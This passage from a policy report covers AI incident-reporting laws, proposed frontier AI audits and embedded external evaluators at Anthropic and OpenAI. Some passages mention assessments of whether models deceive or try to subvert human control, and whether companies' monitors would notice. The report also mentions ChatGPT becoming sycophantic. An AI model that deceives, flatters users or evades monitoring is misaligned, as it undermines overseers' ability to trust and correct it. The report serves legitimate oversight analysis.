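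The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This excludes most of the failures that outside researchers have documented in deployed systems. For example, a biased hiring tool would not qualify, and a sycophantic chatbot probably would not either.

Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. Confidentiality may encourage developers to report more, but outsiders will not be able to check whether a particular company fixed the fault that led to a report.

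New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows SB 53 closely. On incidents, it differs mainly in setting a shorter reporting deadline. Neither law requires an independent audit, and developers choose most of the tests. Because the states can penalise a developer for breaking its own published plan, a cautious company has a reason to promise less.

### Audits that expire when conditions change

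*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for audits of leading AI companies, would require outside access, which these state laws do not. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of unreleased models and how it makes safety decisions. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

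Auditors would examine safety culture and governance periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. Gomez and colleagues describe the same pattern for internal audits. In their analysis, findings about a model go out of date fastest and cost the most to renew, while findings about governance last longest and cost the least. A company that saved money by auditing only its governance would therefore miss the findings that most need renewing.

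Each finding would come with a list of its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them failed. An audit of a hiring tool might remain valid only while the supplier's software reported a particular model name, the pass mark stayed between 55 and 65, and no group's share of applicants changed by more than ten percentage points. If the employer raised the pass mark to 70, the audit would expire that day, whereas a New York audit would remain valid until the end of its year.

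An audit can expire automatically only if somebody measures the conditions it depends on. In 2025, Anthropic misrouted requests, which changed how Claude behaved but not the model's name, so an audit with the conditions above would not have expired. A stated time limit would still be useful as a second condition.

The proposal also defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is the best practice of early 2026, when auditors relied heavily on what the company told them and mainly assessed particular systems. At Level 2, which the proposal recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's claims and assess the company as a whole. At Level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so even in a very thorough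 audit, auditors must still assume some honesty from the company.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Outside evaluators used to test most models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company developing it long before release, and because much of the risk depends on the company's procedures. Apollo Research is an evaluator and would benefit from wider access, but the argument is sound, because a test of the finished model cannot show whether the company's monitors covered every internal use of earlier versions.

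In early 2026, METR, another nonprofit evaluator, piloted an assessment that it intended to repeat periodically, whether or not anyone released a new model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot, which covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined the companies' most capable internal models over one month.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would have continuing, "employee-like" access. The company gave six people equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*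 announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuing | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Four months |
| Subject | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
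| Access | Employee-like | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Limits on publication | Redaction of non-public information | Redaction of non-public information, and no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Redaction of confidential information, and limits on using what employees say |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the Transluce team's access is not comparable to an employee's. The team may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve the team's members. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators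 employee-level access.

Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. This right is useful because readers who know that evidence is missing can at least give the conclusion less weight.

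METR published its first results from inside Anthropic on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement 113 days after 15 July, which is about the typical interval between major models. METR may well have raised it with Anthropic sooner, but even assessors with deep access produce outdated findings if they take months to publish them.

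METR's access at Anthropic seems close to Level 2 in *Frontier AI Auditing*, although its November work covered one kind of risk and did not assess the whole company. The Transluce pilot is narrower still. Both are repeated or extended audits, and neither gives outsiders a live feed of measurements with a set response when a measurement crosses a limit.

### Who pays, and who can check the result

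Cost is a common objection to frequent checks. METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At an assumed $400,000 a year per person, that comes to about $210,000, which a leading AI company could easily afford. Qualified assessors are harder to find than the money. METR and Transluce also refuse payment for this work to protect their independence, so others have to fund it, and *Frontier AI Auditing* urgently calls for payment models that depend less on the audited company.

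Money matters more for a small supplier of hiring tools. The EU's rules allow smaller companies simpler documentation and lower penalties. Suppliers can also check things that change slowly less often, or share the cost of testing an underlying model they all use. But an applicant suffers as much from a small company's biased tool as from a large one's, so simpler paperwork is easier to justify than less testing.

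Confidentiality is a harder problem. Companies reasonably fear that an audit could expose trade secrets or help criminals. Resident assessors can avoid this by seeing the evidence and publishing only their conclusions, but readers then can't check the evidence themselves. METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other AI developers.

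When a committee of the UK Parliament then asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined in a letter of 4 December to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers can therefore rely on METR's conclusion only as far as they trust its judgement.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that such trust is premature. Accountants can audit a company because they have settled methods and standard claims to check, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. Researchers need to see the evidence to develop one. The objection is weaker for hiring tools, because auditors at least know how to calculate a selection rate.

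A company can show the full evidence to someone with authority without publishing it. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes sending full reports to regulators in some cases. A regulator is the better recipient because a board committee belongs to the organisation being examined. However, the regulator would need staff who can understand the material and keep it secret.

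### Assessors who grow close to the company

People who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share their assumptions, or avoid criticism for fear of losing access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but bank supervisors get their authority from the law.

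METR refuses payment and can publish without a veto, which partly answers the objection. It also publicly questioned whether Anthropic had missed its own warning threshold, which is some evidence against capture. But METR agreed with the company on the main point, that risk was low, and a single early review is little evidence of how assessors will behave after years of working inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends publishing financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors.

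These measures would not give assessors any power. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded assessments may achieve little if their findings do not influence decisions about development. A law could guarantee access and let a regulator act on what the assessors find. Without such a law, a company that disliked a report could end the arrangement, though it would have to explain the decision to a suspicious public.

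### Rules that discourage improvements

If every change requires a new audit, a company may postpone useful changes. Suppose a fault causes 200 extra mistakes a day. A review that delayed a working repair by 90 days would allow 18,000 more mistakes. When ChatGPT became sycophantic, OpenAI restored an earlier model within days. Waiting for an audit first would have kept the sycophantic model in use longer.

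As adopted in 2024, the AI Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, until their design changes significantly. This could also give a provider a reason not to improve an outdated screener, since it would avoid the new duties, at least for a while.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by reviewing only major changes, approving predictable ones in advance, and letting companies make urgent repairs first and answer for them afterwards. Change control plans work well for advance approval when the manufacturer controls its software and can specify a test for each update. An employer that rents a language model usually cannot describe the next model in advance, but it could still commit to a test that any successor must pass before it screens real applicants, which would leave the provider free to keep developing its models.

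### What has evidence behind it

Most of these arrangements are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce harm. In early December 2026, they stood as follows.

| Arrangement | Status | Evidence about outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's yearly audits | In force since 2023 | Studies of compliance, but none that shows whether hiring became fairer |
| FDA change control plans | In use | Recall records exist for AI devices, but studies of recalls have not isolated the effect of the plans |
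| EU code for general-purpose models | In use by signatories | Too early to measure |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | First public summary of incidents due in 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | None yet |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 | None yet |
| Embedded assessors | First findings in November 2026 | Published findings, but no measured effect on behaviour or harm |
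| *Frontier AI Auditing* | A proposal | None, though parts of it resemble existing practice |

The better evidence about outcomes comes from less formal arrangements, such as Gender Shades and OpenAI's own monitoring of ChatGPT. These cases suggest that public comparison and continuous monitoring can lead to corrections, but they do not show that a law requiring either would have the same effect.

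The EU's postponement gives researchers a chance to better study the effects of its high-risk rules. From December 2027 to August 2028, the rules will apply to stand-alone systems such as hiring tools but not to AI in products such as medical devices. Researchers could compare how complaints or error rates change in the two groups over those eight months. The groups differ in many ways, so comparing stand-alone systems inside and outside the EU would be a useful second test. Either study would need measurements from well before December 2027.
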